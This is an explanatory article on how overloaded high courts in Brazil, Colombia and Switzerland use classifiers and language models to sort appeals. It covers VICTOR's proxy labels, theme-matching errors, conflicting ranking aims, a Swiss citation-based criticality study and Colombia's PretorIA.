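# AI Sorting of Appeals in Overloaded High Courts: Contested Objectives, Errors and Undetected Drift

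## How overloaded high courts sort appeals and where AI is used

In a high court, sorting appeals, also called triage, means labeling, grouping, ranking or routing them before a judge decides them. Clerks have always done this by hand. They check that an appeal arrived in time, and if it raises the same question as several hundred others, they put it with those to wait. Over the past decade, some courts have passed parts of this work to software, at first to programs that label documents and more recently to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

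An appeal's routing is the path it takes after sorting. It may go to a judge for full review, receive a standard decision based on precedent, or return to the court it came from. In the courts with the heaviest caseloads, a large share of appeals never get full review, and their routing largely determines their outcome.

### Why the caseloads are so large

Much of the evidence on AI sorting comes from two Brazilian courts. The Supreme Federal Court (STF), with eleven justices, is the final authority on the constitution, and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), with 33 judges, is the final authority on federal statutes. In 2025 the STJ received a record 508,666 cases, about 15,400 per judge, and issued 781,783 decisions, according to its *Relatório do Presidente* (2026). It had counted about 485,000 new cases in 2024.

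Herman Benjamin, who presided over the STJ until August 2026, blames its transformation into a universal third instance, open to anyone who lost in one of the 27 state courts of justice or the six federal regional courts. He contrasts it with France, where the Court of Cassation and the Council of State have around 200 judges each and decide some 10,000 to 20,000 cases a year. (His comparison also credits India's Supreme Court with only about a thousand decisions a year. That is probably a count of full judgments, since the Indian court disposes of far more matters than that at the admission stage.)

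The mix of cases matters more for sorting than the total. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), lawyers working from the STJ's statistical bulletin, count 316,153 challenges to a lower court's refusal to send an appeal up, which is itself a sorting decision. These challenges made up more than 60% of the year's intake. Special appeals proper, the kind the court exists to hear, came to 53,751.

The STF has the same mix on a smaller scale. Its *Prestação Jurisdicional* (2025) records 41,084 new cases in the first half of 2025. Of these, 25,892 were appeals, and 21,123 of those appeals contested a lower court's refusal to let an appeal through. Only 2.6% of these challenges succeeded, compared with 23.6% of the appeals that the lower court had let through. The rate across both kinds was 6.2%. The case for triage rests on figures like these, because most of the reading does not change the outcome.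 They also show why triage is risky, since the few appeals that will succeed are mixed in with a very large number that will not.

Caseloads have fallen at the STF and the STJ, but neither decline shows what AI sorting achieved, because both courts also used other means to reduce them. *STF fecha 2025 com o menor volume de processos em duas décadas* (Mac Cord, 2026) reports that the STF ended 2025 with 21,062 pending cases, down from a peak of 150,001 in 2006. The main cause was a legal rule called general repercussion, which requires an appeal to raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the two parties. The court lists the question as a numbered theme and answers it once, and the answer then applies to every appeal that raises it. In the first half of 2025 the justices decided 26 themes, which by the STF's count released more than 82,000 cases that lower courts had put on hold.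 The backlog had already dropped to 45,245 by 2017, before the court presented its first AI sorting tool. Justice Flávio Dino concludes that well-chosen legal reforms work, and he opposes mass use of AI in the courts even under human supervision. At the STJ, cases awaiting a first decision fell from 190,869 in October 2024 to 74,718 in mid-2026, but over the same period the court brought in as many as 350 temporary judges to help.

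In Colombia, anyone can ask a judge for urgent protection of a fundamental right through an action called a tutela. Judges send all their tutela rulings to the Constitutional Court, which may select some for review. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2026) reports that the court receives more than 600,000 a year. Unlike a Brazilian appeal, which must end in some decision, however short, a tutela that the Colombian court does not select is left as the lower judge decided it.

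### Classifiers, language models, recall and precision

Much of the older sorting software consists of classifiers. A classifier assigns a document a label from a fixed list, usually with a score for how strongly the text fits. To train it, engineers supply thousands of past documents with the answers they want, known as training labels, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The program then applies the same numbers to new documents. An output counts as correct if it matches the recorded label. In a court, these are often proxy labels, which are facts already on file, such as a tag a clerk once attached, used in place of the legal criterion.

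A language model is a larger program, trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, that can respond to instructions in ordinary prose. Court staff can ask it to check whether an appeal answers every ground of the lower court's refusal, and get a usable reply without first assembling labelled examples.

Two numbers describe how well either kind of program finds the appeals that matter. Suppose 10,000 appeals arrive, and 600 of them deserve full review under the law. The system flags 900 for a judge's attention, and 450 of those 900 are deserving ones. Then:

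- Recall, the share of deserving appeals that the system flags, is 450 ÷ 600, or 75%.
- Precision, the share of flagged appeals that are deserving, is 450 ÷ 900, or 50%.

Low precision wastes judges' time, in this example on 450 files they didn't need to open. Low recall harms litigants, 150 of whom in this example had appeals that deserved full review but were wrongly screened out. A court can usually raise recall by flagging more appeals, but this lowers precision, so a court short of judges has a constant reason to accept lower recall.

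### One appeal from filing to judge

A hypothetical retired teacher in Brazil believes that her state miscalculated her pension. She loses in the state court of justice and files an extraordinary appeal, which goes to the STF. The stages below follow her appeal, though courts do not always take them in this order and a single tool may cover several.

Somebody must first work out what the file contains. It may run to hundreds of pages, some of them scanned images, and staff or software have to find the judgment under appeal, the appeal itself and the proof of payment among them. Mistakes at this point are easy to make and hard to see. If the wrong document is taken for the appeal, every later stage relies on the wrong text. The court has not yet issued a decision, so the teacher can object only when the error surfaces in a ruling, typically by asking the court to correct an omission. By December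 2024 the STJ had introduced AI at this stage to register new cases and suggest the next procedural step, according to STJ (2024), which also mentions that engineers had trained Athos, one of the court's older AI systems, on 2.1 million documents.

Next, the appeal must be admissible, which means it must meet certain conditions before a court will consider its substance. For example, she must have filed in time and answered every ground of the judgment against her. The state court checks this first, and if it refuses to send the appeal up, she can challenge the refusal before the STF. There her file will most likely go to the Presidency, the office of the court's president, rather than to an individual justice. The STF registered 24,694 cases to its Presidency in the first half of 2025, nearly all of them appeals, while the other justices received 7,006 appeals between them. The STJ works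 in a similar way. In the year to 29 September, about 160,000 of 388,000 cases, or 41%, went to its Presidency for screening (STJ, 2025).

An error here harms the litigant most, because the appeal ends without anyone considering its substance and the judgment below becomes final. She can contest the refusal through an internal appeal to a panel of judges, but this is unlikely to succeed. The STJ's screening unit, known as the ARP, stopped more than 250,000 cases between August 2024 and July 2026, and the STJ reports that its panels upheld 98.47% of the unit's refusals up to March 2026. That is only partly reassuring, because the court does not explain whether the percentage covers all refusals or only contested ones, and no panel reviews a refusal that the litigant does not contest.

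A 2026 amendment to the STJ's internal rules changes how refusals are contested. Once detailed regulations are in place, the Presidency can decide the internal appeals against its own ARP-assisted refusals within the court's subject-matter divisions, so these challenges no longer need to go to the individual judges' offices. This will save time, but the drawback is that the office that made the first decision gains a larger part in reviewing it.

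The STJ also uses AI at this stage, having finished rolling out a tool for AI-assisted admissibility checks in June 2026. The court describes the tool only as "new technological resources" for moving cases along and gives no error rate. A 2026 statute also changes the legal test by requiring the federal-law question to be relevant before the STJ can hear a special appeal. This adds a judgement of importance to what had been a more technical checklist.

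If the teacher's appeal survives, staff match it to precedent. At the STF, they check whether her pension question is one of the numbered themes. If the justices have already decided that theme, she gets a standard decision. Otherwise she waits, and 137 themes were undecided at the end of June 2025. If the match is wrong, her appeal may be decided on a question she didn't raise or be held for years until that question is decided.

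Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets a party argue that her case differs from the theme and should go ahead, but her remedies are weak in practice. If the state court blocks her appeal because it thinks a theme disposes of it, her challenge goes to a panel of that same court, not to a higher court in Brasília. She can then try filing a complaint asking the STF to enforce its own rulings. The STF received 6,319 of these complaints in the first half of 2025, up from 4,581 a year earlier. People file them for many reasons, so the rise is not a measure of matching errors, but it adds to the workload that matching is meant to reduce.

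VICTOR, a classifier the STF developed with the University of Brasília, is designed for this stage. Trained on labelled past appeals, it suggests likely themes for court officials to confirm. *Victor*, an entry in a catalogue by the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) and UNESCO, describes it as a working tool, based on a Council of Europe listing consulted in March 2025. Its status after that date is uncertain.

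According to its IRCAI entry, VICTOR takes about five seconds for an analysis. The entry has no timing for a human doing the same job, so the often-repeated claim that VICTOR cut a 40-minute task to seconds needs another source for the 40 minutes. Even with that source, the comparison would be lopsided, because the five seconds cover only the computer's time and an official still has to confirm the theme. The relevant comparison for the court would be between the clerk's time with VICTOR and without it.

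Grouping is a looser form of matching. Staff look for appeals that resemble one another, whether or not a precedent exists yet, to pick lead cases or handle the rest in bulk. The STJ has added an AI function to its precedent system that shows judges' offices which cases they may need to put on hold. If the teacher's file has one fact the others lack, nobody may look for it once the file is in the batch. She can contest an order putting her case on hold, but she has no order to contest if a clerk informally groups her case with others to prepare forty drafts in an afternoon.

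In Brazil, a low rank delays the teacher's appeal, which at her age may be a serious loss, but the appeal remains pending. The stakes are higher in Colombia because the court will never reach the cases at the bottom of the list. PretorIA, in use at the Constitutional Court since 2020, helps staff find tutela rulings that may merit review. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes it as a trained search engine and stresses that people still review each case and select cases by hand. It also reports that PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day. Since 600,000 tutelas a year is roughly 2,500 per working day, 4,500 may be the count on busy days or the system's capacity.

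According to the same Oxford page, Prometea, the Argentine system that inspired PretorIA, is 96% accurate and cut the time needed to select urgent cases in Colombia from 96 days to two minutes. The page does not explain how either figure was measured, and two minutes cannot include the human review that it elsewhere says is required. Decree 2591 of 1991, which governs the tutela, lets the court choose cases without giving reasons. If the court passes over a case, the claimant cannot appeal and can only hope that a justice or the national Ombudsman presses the court to take it.

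The last step is to assign the appeal to a chamber or a judge. The STJ divides its work among three sections, for public, private and criminal law, and a wrong subject label can send a file to the wrong one. This is usually the least serious error in the process, because the judges who receive the file can see that it is not theirs, either party can point it out, and the result is some delay.

### Where sorting turns into deciding

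In principle, software and clerks sort cases and judges decide them. This describes PretorIA reasonably well, since the system produces a set of cases for people to read. The description is less accurate where a sorting route ends in a ready-made text.

Miranda (2025), in a University of Brasília dissertation, presents admissibility at the STF as a system of filters for extracting standardised draft decisions. In such a system, the label given to an appeal determines which draft is used. Once an official has confirmed that the teacher's appeal falls under a theme that went against pensioners, little remains except to insert her name and sign. The judge who signs has legally made the decision, but may have decided little at that moment. The STJ's Presidency averaged 830 decisions or orders a day in 2024, by the court's own count. One person working eight hours on nothing else would have about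 35 seconds for each. In practice a staff unit prepares them, so how carefully a case is handled depends mostly on how carefully the unit sorted the file.

Defenders of the practice rightly point out that the justices did decide the teacher's question, at length and in public, when they decided the theme. Applying that answer to thousands of identical appeals treats like cases alike, and deliberating afresh on each would be slower and probably less consistent. This defence holds for every appeal that raises the question, but it doesn't cover an appeal wrongly matched to the theme, because the match alone decides that appeal.

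STJ Logos, a newer language-model system in use since February 2025, analyses case files and helps staff draft decisions, so the same program can analyse an appeal and propose an answer to it in one sitting. The litigant sees only the ruling, which cites a precedent and carries a judge's name. If she contests it, she must argue against the precedent, usually without knowing whether a person or a program first connected it to her case.

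## Matching an appeal to a listed legal question

### The legal test

Brazil's constitution requires anyone who files an extraordinary appeal to show that its constitutional question has general repercussion. The STF can refuse the appeal on this ground only if two-thirds of its members (eight of the eleven justices) agree. The Code of Civil Procedure also requires the question to be economically, politically, socially or legally relevant and to go beyond the parties' interests.

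Only the STF can rule on whether a question has general repercussion. It does so once for each question, usually in an online vote, and the question gets a theme number whatever the result. Dourado and Castro, who work in the STF's precedent office, count 1,309 themes by June 2024 in *O resgate do valor constitucional do recurso extraordinário pela repercussão geral*. The court had recognised general repercussion in 860 of them and refused it in 431. It accepted that the question was constitutional in only 47 of the refusals, and held in the rest that the question belonged to ordinary legislation.

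Someone must separately decide whether each appeal falls under an existing theme. According to Dourado and Castro, the lower courts that apply a theme must check whether the case fits the facts the precedent assumed and raises the questions that mattered there. If there is a solid difference, the precedent does not govern the case. A shared subject is therefore not enough, since two appeals can both concern interest on government debts but raise different questions.

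What follows for the litigant depends on the status of the theme:

- If the STF has recognised the theme but not yet decided it, the appeal normally goes back to the court it came from and waits. A freeze on all similar cases nationwide is not automatic, because the STF has held that ordering one is discretionary, as Miranda (2018) explains. A template by Rio de Janeiro's public prosecutors, MPRJ's *Modelo de Suspensão Processual*, cites one such order. In March 2022, six days after the STF recognised Theme 1199, on whether changes to the law on official misconduct apply retroactively, Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended special appeals on that point.
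- If the STF has decided the theme, the lower court applies the answer, and cases on hold resume for that purpose.
- If the STF refused general repercussion, the appeal fails, however good its argument. An example from a list kept by Bahia's state court, TJBA's *Planilha Temas STF Transito em julgado* (2025), is Theme 7, on whether a judge may reduce a fine for disobeying a court order when nobody has asked for a reduction.
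- If no theme fits, somebody has to consider the appeal's own question, which may become a new theme.

### What the software is told to find

A system's specification is what its builders in effect tell it to find or optimise through its labels, scoring rule or written instructions, which can differ from what they meant it to find. The STF wanted a program to identify the themes an appeal legally falls under. A classifier trained on past appeals has a slightly different specification, which is to output the themes that staff recorded for appeals with similar text.

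The theme that staff record for an appeal is a proxy for the legal criterion, which is whether the appeal raises the question in that theme. Training compares the program's outputs only with the recorded themes, so where staff missed a theme or recorded the wrong one, the program gets credit for agreeing with them. A high score on such data therefore measures agreement with the staff.

### How the VICTOR dataset was built

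The public version of VICTOR's training data comes from a University of Brasília team. *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2020) describes 45,532 extraordinary appeals containing 692,966 documents and 4,603,784 pages, or about 100 pages per appeal. Many pages were scans, some with stamps and handwriting, so the team first converted the images into text. They then reduced words to their stems, removed very common words and turned each citation of a statute into a single unit.

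The court's own staff supplied the themes, checking them by hand when an appeal arrived. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put this manual sorting at 22,000 hours for the roughly 42,000 cases the court received every six months, or about half an hour per case. According to Junquilho and Maia Filho's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, a team of lawyers at the university received appeals that the staff had already classified. The lawyers read the files under each theme, picked out keywords that seemed to identify it, and had colleagues review the choice. The engineers then compared these keywords with what their own programs had found. Neither account mentions anyone reassessing whether the staff had picked the right theme.

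The dataset has separate labels for only the 28 most frequent themes. The highest-numbered is 975, so the STF's list must already have had at least that many entries, and fewer than 3% of them got their own label. But these few themes account for a large share of the work. *Projeto Victor* (Maia Filho and Junquilho, 2018) reports that the 27 themes used in the first tests made up 60% of those the court regularly identified.

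The choice of themes also varied. Junquilho and Maia Filho's later case study lists 28 frequent themes, but six of them are not among the dataset's 28. One of the six is Theme 548, on the state's duty to provide nursery places, so an appeal about a nursery place would have its own label only under the case study's list.

The dataset groups all the remaining themes into a single class, numbered 0. (This is separate from "Others", its label for documents outside the five main kinds of court paper.) A little over half of the appeals are in class 0, so their label doesn't identify their theme. That share can be worked out from the score Luz de Araujo and colleagues report for a dummy program that puts every appeal in class 0. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averages 2.41% over the 29 classes. Since it scores zero on the other 28, it must score about 70% on class 0.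 Its recall there is perfect, so if p is its precision, F1 = 2p/(1 + p), and p, which is also the share of appeals in class 0, is about 0.54.

An appeal under a rare theme should follow that theme, while an appeal that raises a new question needs someone to consider it on its own terms. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assume that every appeal belongs to at least one theme, so their labels have no category for a new question. A program trained on these labels can put such an appeal in class 0, give it no label or match it wrongly to one of the 28 themes. It can make the same errors with appeals under themes that the court lists after training. When the program assigns an appeal to class 0, an official still has to search more than a thousand themes by other means.

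The STF has since added a tool that does not depend on theme labels. VitórIA, launched in May 2023, groups appeals with similar content so that staff can spot recurring questions. The precedent office once used it to find at least 247 appeals raising similar questions, and Dourado and Castro found at least nine themes in which the court's published reasons mention the tool. VitórIA helps with new questions that many appeals raise, but an appeal that is alone in raising its question forms no group and still depends on someone reading it.

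### From the law to the label

The worry about proxy labels can be set out as an argument:

1. The law asks whether the appeal raises the same question as the theme.
2. The label records which theme staff once attached to the appeal.
3. The model learns to reproduce the label.
4. Therefore, the model applies the law only as far as past tagging did.

The law does require an appeal to raise the same question as the listed one, but whether it does depends on which facts the precedent relied on. The STF publishes its answer to each theme as a thesis, often a single sentence, that leaves out most of the facts. Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas make this point in CONPEDI's conference volume *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias IV* (2025) and argue that a model therefore needs the reasoning behind a thesis as well as its text.

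Silveira and her co-authors discuss a hypothetical about the ritual slaughter of animals in Afro-Brazilian religions, which the STF has upheld. For the hypothetical, they assume that the court did so only on condition that the animal does not suffer and that people eat it afterwards. If an appeal arrives in which neither condition holds, they think VICTOR should still link it to the precedent, and the judge should then consider whether the difference matters. It is doubtful that the court set these conditions, since *Minorias religiosas e sacrifício de animais* (Lopes and Ciríaco, 2022) summarises the thesis without either of them.

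Despite such disputes, a label can still be legally wrong. An appeal about bank interest is plainly not about nursery places, and most matches are closer to that kind of case than to the disputed one.

Both accounts of the project support the view that the label only records what staff did. A defender of VICTOR can accept this and reply that staff tagging is the court's own working interpretation of its themes. This reply has considerable merit. The staff work under the court's president, and Lira, Santos and Miranda (2020), writing from inside the STF, describe the screening of appeals as a strategic project of the Presidency. Their tags also affected real cases. Labels from outside professors might be more carefully reasoned, but they would have less authority and would not obviously be more consistent.

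The reply works best for narrow themes. Junquilho and Maia Filho give the example of Theme 951, on whether federal employees are owed a 47.11% adjustment to a particular salary advance. Hardly any other legal question resembles it, so the tag will rarely be legally wrong. They contrast it with Theme 339, on the duty to give reasons for judgments, and Theme 660, on the right to be heard. Appeals that raise these broader questions often fit several themes at once. Yet the dataset seems to have almost exactly one label per appeal, since the dummy program's scores imply that class 0 holds about 54% of the labels as well as 54% of the appeals. When an appeal fitted several themes, the records apparently kept only one of them.

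The tag a clerk gives an appeal at intake is provisional, since a judge who later disagrees can reroute the appeal. The training data will reflect the judge's view only if someone also corrects the tag, and neither account of the project describes such a step. Without it, the model learns the clerk's first view even in cases where the court later rejected it.

**Does the model learn to reproduce the label?** Training rewards this, but the model does not copy the labels exactly. If clerks make occasional random mistakes, a model trained on thousands of appeals will tend to learn the usual pattern and ignore those mistakes, so it may do better than a tired clerk. But the model will learn a mistake that most clerks share, because that mistake is part of the pattern.

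The model may also assign the right label for reasons unrelated to the legal question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their classifier did better when it had certificates and other papers that experts at the court considered less informative, as well as the main documents. The experts may have underrated those papers, or the papers may contain clues, such as the name of an agency or the court of origin, that tend to accompany a theme without being part of its question. The court of origin is legally relevant to Theme 800, which concerns appeals from small-claims courts, but usually not to a theme about calculating pensions.

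A model can do better than individual clerks by averaging out their occasional mistakes. It can also do worse, because it has only 28 named themes, while they have the whole list. But these labels alone do not let it correct a misreading the staff shared.

### An appeal with the right words and a different question

In 2017 the STF decided Theme 810, on how much interest and inflation adjustment governments owe on court debts. Law 11.960 of 2009 had changed the rules. For debts unrelated to tax, the court let governments pay interest at the savings-account rate but required them to adjust for inflation using a consumer price index. Lower courts had put more than 150,000 cases on hold until the ruling.

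Suppose that in 2019 a retired nurse is collecting a debt from her state. A final judgment, no longer open to appeal, sets the interest at 1% a month. The state court instead applies the savings rate, taken here as 0.5% a month for simplicity. On 100,000 reais over five years, at simple interest, this reduces her interest from 60,000 reais to 30,000. She files an extraordinary appeal, arguing that a court cannot use the savings rate to rewrite a final judgment. She does not dispute the rate in general.

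The best theme classifier in the 2020 paper would count the words in the appeal, ignoring their order and discarding any word found in fewer than 10% of the documents. It would then score the appeal for each theme and assign every theme that scores at least 0.5. The nurse's appeal contains many terms typical of Theme 810, such as interest, savings, public treasury and the number of the 2009 law. It also mentions a final judgment, but so do many other court files, and word counts cannot show that this judgment came first and fixed the rate. The mention might even point to Theme 660, which extends to some disputes over the limits of final judgments. The classifier could therefore suggest 810, 660, both or neither, but none of its labels describes her question.

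A current language model processes sentences in order and could well detect the final judgment. But if engineers trained it on the same tags, the training would still reward it for answering "810" whenever the staff had chosen that tag.

A clerk would open the main documents. Junquilho and Maia Filho report that staff gave priority to five: the judgment under appeal, the appeal itself, any challenge to a refusal to send the appeal up, the lower court's order and the original ruling. The clerk can see from these what the nurse is arguing. Deciding what to do about it is harder, because the clerk has the same list of themes and 810 is the closest entry. With thousands of other files waiting, it is easy to choose 810. A careful clerk would note the difference and pass the file to someone who can decide whether it matters.

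A judge has to decide whether the reasons for the Theme 810 decision extend to a rate that a final judgment has fixed. The theme's title is not enough to settle this, so the judge must read the opinions and weigh equal treatment of the government's creditors against the finality of judgments.

Dourado and Castro report that after the 2017 decision the STF received a significant number of appeals in which lower courts had declined to apply Theme 810 because a final judgment set a different rate. The STF made the issue a new theme, number 1170, and held in December 2023 that the statutory interest rate applies even in those cases, so the nurse would have lost. Matching her appeal to Theme 810 in 2019 would have produced the same result, but it would have treated the question as settled four years before the court decided it.

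To avoid that match, she would do best to raise Theme 810 herself. She needs to identify the fact that sets her case apart, show where the file proves it, and explain why the reasons for the precedent do not apply to it. Dourado and Castro say that the existence of a theme increases the burden of argument on a party who wants to distinguish her case. Marques (2023) finds that courts mostly deal with such distinctions at second instance, so she will probably have to meet that burden in her own state. If the state court rejects her argument and blocks the appeal on the basis of the theme, she can challenge that decision only within the same court, as with the teacher in the earlier example.

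Even if she shows that her question is not the one in Theme 810, she must still show that it has general repercussion of its own. The more unusual her facts are, the easier it is to distinguish the theme and the harder it is to claim that her question matters to anyone else. Since 2020 the STF's rules have also let it refuse general repercussion for a single case, without listing a theme. The final-judgment issue got a hearing because many appeals shared it. A litigant whose case is unique could be right that the theme does not fit and still never get an answer.

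## Ranking appeals by importance, urgency or merit

Whether an appeal falls under a listed theme is a question with a right answer, at least in principle. Which of two appeals should come first has no right answer until the court decides what the ranking is for. Courts and engineers tend to speak of "important" or "priority" cases, and these words can refer to at least four aims:

- Value as precedent: how much a ruling would settle for people other than the parties.
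- Urgency: how much the person is harmed by waiting.
- Likelihood of error: the chance that the lower court got it wrong.
- Speed of disposal: how little of the court's time the case needs.

### Three appeals in four orders

Suppose three appeals arrive on the same day. A patient needs a drug this month. The lower judge applied settled law and was probably right to find the medical evidence too thin. A company challenges a new tax, raising a point that no high court has considered. It has already paid the tax and will get the money back with interest if it wins. A shopkeeper appeals an order to repay a loan. Her case matters to nobody else, but a receipt in the file shows that she had already repaid the loan.

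| Aim | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value as precedent | Company | Patient | Shopkeeper |
| Urgency | Patient | Shopkeeper | Company |
| Likelihood of error | Shopkeeper | Company | Patient |
| Speed of disposal | Shopkeeper | Patient | Company |

Some of the middle places are debatable. The company's appeal ranks second for likelihood of error because, without precedent, the lower court could easily have decided the other way. The patient's case has a little value as precedent because other patients bring similar claims. But first place is fairly clear in every row, and no two rows have the same order.

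A court can combine the aims, but the order then depends on the weights. For example, each appeal could get three points for ranking first on an aim, two for second and one for third. With equal weights, the shopkeeper gets 9 points, the patient 8 and the company 7. If value as precedent counts triple, the company gets 13, the patient 12 and the shopkeeper 11, which reverses the order. An engineer who sets such a weight, or picks a training label that reflects only one of the aims, decides for the court how much each aim matters, perhaps without noticing.

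### Predicting influence at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

Stern, Kawamura and colleagues (2024), in *From Citations to Criticality*, tested how well software can rank cases by their value as precedent. Many courts have huge backlogs, and the team wanted a form of triage to help a court decide which cases to hear sooner or give to more experienced judges. They collected 138,531 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2002 to 2023, about 61% of them in German and the rest in French or Italian.

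The European Court of Human Rights has legal experts grade the importance of its cases. Stern and colleagues wanted a much larger dataset than experts could grade, so they derived two labels automatically. The first label is "critical" if the Swiss court published the case as a leading decision and "non-critical" otherwise. The court gives this status to rulings that influence how the law is interpreted. In the years used for testing, 950 of 26,239 cases, or 3.6%, were critical.

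The second label ranks the leading decisions by how often the court's later judgments cite them, with less weight for older ones:

score = citations × (year − 2002 + 1) / (2023 − 2002 + 1)

A leading decision from 2003 with 110 citations scores 110 × 2/22, or 10. One from 2020 with 12 citations scores 12 × 19/22, or about 10.4, so it ranks slightly higher. The weighting partly makes up for newer decisions having had less time to collect citations. The team then split the ranking at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles into four classes, from critical-1 (the least influential) to critical-4. This label has the advantage that a computer can recalculate it as new citations come in.

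The programs had to predict these labels from either the facts of each decision, which recount what happened, or the considerations, which give the court's legal reasoning. Stern and colleagues intended the facts for triage and the considerations for choosing leading decisions, which the court does at the end of each year, after the rulings.

The team fine-tuned 13 fairly small language models, meaning it took models already trained on general text and trained them further on labelled cases. Some were general multilingual models, such as XLM-R and mT5, while others, such as SwissBERT and three Legal-Swiss models, had been trained on Swiss text. The training cases ran to 2015 and the test cases came from 2018 to 2022, which is realistic because a court would also use past cases to sort future ones. The team also tried two much larger models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, zero-shot, meaning with written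 instructions but no training on the task.

The scores below are macro F1, which is the average of each class's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Nearly every column has a different best fine-tuned model.

| | Leading decision, from facts | Leading decision, from considerations | Citation class, from facts | Citation class, from considerations |
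|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| Always the commonest class | 49.1 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 58.1 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

The score of 58.1 for finding leading decisions from the facts is only nine points above the 49.1 that a program would get by never flagging anything. Most of the average comes from ordinary cases, which are easy to classify. If the model is nearly perfect on those, its F1 on leading decisions must be around 20%. The same estimate is about 45% when the model uses the considerations, so the court's reasoning is far more informative than the facts.

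The citation results are worse. Only three of the 13 fine-tuned models beat random guessing when predicting from the facts. The best did so by 1.7 points, but its score had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across training runs. Only XLM-R Large beat random guessing when predicting from the considerations. The scores are low partly because the scoring method heavily marks down a model that does badly in one language. But the best score from the facts in German alone was still only 25.4. The study therefore gives a court no good reason to think that software can predict from the facts which leading decisions later judgments will cite most.

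Stern and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models consistently outperform the larger ones. This is right for leading decisions, where every fine-tuned model beat both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. For citation classes predicted from the facts, GPT-3.5 appears to tie with the second-best fine-tuned model, but the two scores come from different cases. To save money and keep the test cases unseen, the team ran the large models only on a sample from 2016 and 2017. On cases from those years, ten of the 13 fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5, and the best scored 32.2. That comparison is also imperfect because the team had used the same cases to decide when to stop training the smaller models.

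Both large models are now several generations old. A current one might do much better, but it would still have the same problem with missing information.

### What citation counts leave out

The labels measure a case's influence, so ranking cases by them differs from triage in an emergency room, which ranks by urgency. A court that used the labels to decide which cases to hear sooner would hear the company's case first and leave both the patient and the shopkeeper waiting. This may be acceptable for a court that exists mainly to develop the law.

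Citations are also an incomplete measure of influence. The Swiss label counts only citations in the Federal Supreme Court's own judgments, so it misses a ruling's influence on lower courts and officials. A ruling that prompts parliament to rewrite a statute may be very influential yet collect few citations, because the old statute no longer applies. Judges may also cite a decision on a routine procedural test very often, even if it settled nothing new. The citation label also doesn't rank the 96% of cases that are not leading decisions. Stern and colleagues discussed the labels at length with lawyers and still call the task "somewhat artificial".

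Much of the information in the study exists only after judgment, including citations, publication as a leading decision, and the court's reasoning. The team also took the facts from the court's finished decisions. Whoever writes the facts section of a judgment usually knows the outcome and can leave out what turned out not to matter. When an appeal arrives, the court has only the parties' arguments, the lower court's judgment and the rest of the file. A realistic test of triage would use those documents, and the scores could well be lower.

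The labels also depend on what the court did with the case. If an appeal raised an important question but was filed a day late, the court would have dismissed it without answering the question, and the dataset would probably record it as non-critical. A program trained on such labels learns which appeals led to influential rulings, but the court would also want to identify appeals that could have led to such rulings.

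### How Colombia's Constitutional Court chooses tutelas

The Colombian court has to pick a few hundred cases a year from an enormous number of tutela rulings. The main outside account of this selection and of the court's PretorIA software is *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, by Saavedra and Upegui (2021). Both worked at Dejusticia, a Colombian research centre, and wrote the review for Derechos Digitales, a digital-rights organisation. They report that the court received 620,242 tutela files in 2019 and issued 404 tutela rulings, or about one for every 1,500 files, although a single ruling can cover several files.

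Each month, two justices chosen by lot form a selection chamber. They consider only the files that reach them by one of three routes:

- One of the two justices, or a nine-member unit with one person from each justice's office, preselects the file. Law students prepare the summaries for this.
- A citizen asks the chamber to look at it.
- The chamber has already passed over the file, and a justice, the Attorney General, the Ombudsman or the state's legal defence agency insists within 15 days that it look again.

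Most files go back to the court they came from without either justice having considered them.

The court's 2015 internal rules divide the selection criteria into three groups. The "objective" criteria include a new subject, a need to unify case law or clarify a right, and a possible breach of the court's own precedent. The "subjective" ones are the urgency of protecting a right and the need for an approach suited to a particular group. The "supplementary" ones include the fight against corruption, serious harm to public assets, and tutelas that challenge other courts' decisions.

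Three of the four aims are recognisable in these criteria, but speed of disposal is missing. Most of the objective criteria concern value as precedent, though a breach of precedent is a kind of error, and urgency is listed separately. The rules don't rank or weight the criteria, and the list is not exhaustive. The order announcing the selected cases must briefly mention the criteria used, but the chamber's deliberations are confidential.

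Even this much openness is fairly recent. According to Saavedra and Upegui, the court adopted the requirement after the Pretelt scandal, in which a justice was accused of taking bribes to influence which tutelas it selected. Until then, a single article of the rules had governed selection.

### What PretorIA does

PretorIA labels rulings and leaves the ranking to people. Court staff define categories they consider relevant to selection, and the software checks which of these appear in a lower judge's ruling. The court began with tutelas about health.

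In late 2020 the program used rules that staff wrote by hand, based on keywords, text patterns and the relations between them, rather than machine learning. For example, a rule for refused medicines might label a ruling that names a drug near a word for refusal, unless the ruling also mentions that the patient has since received the drug. Writing and testing such rules takes a lot of time and legal knowledge, but staff can see exactly why a ruling received a label, which is harder with a trained classifier such as VICTOR.

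The system gives users labels, a search by label or word, a summary sheet and statistics on recurring issues. The summary sheet only lists the categories found in a ruling. If the court has defined the right categories, a student could search for all recent rulings in which a pregnant woman was refused treatment, but would still have to decide which of them matter.

One weakness of this design is that the program reads the ruling of the judge who may have made the mistake. If that judge overlooked the claimant's disability, the ruling may not mention it, and the corresponding label will be missing. PretorIA is therefore probably better at finding urgent or novel subjects than errors of this kind.

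PretorIA was developed from Prometea, a system that the Buenos Aires public prosecutor's office has used since 2017. Prometea finds similar past cases, predicts the solution and can draft a legal opinion for the prosecutor to sign. Users communicate with it by chat or voice. The Colombian court tried Prometea between November 2018 and January 2019, then had the Argentine university team that built it create PretorIA, a different system that does not predict solutions.

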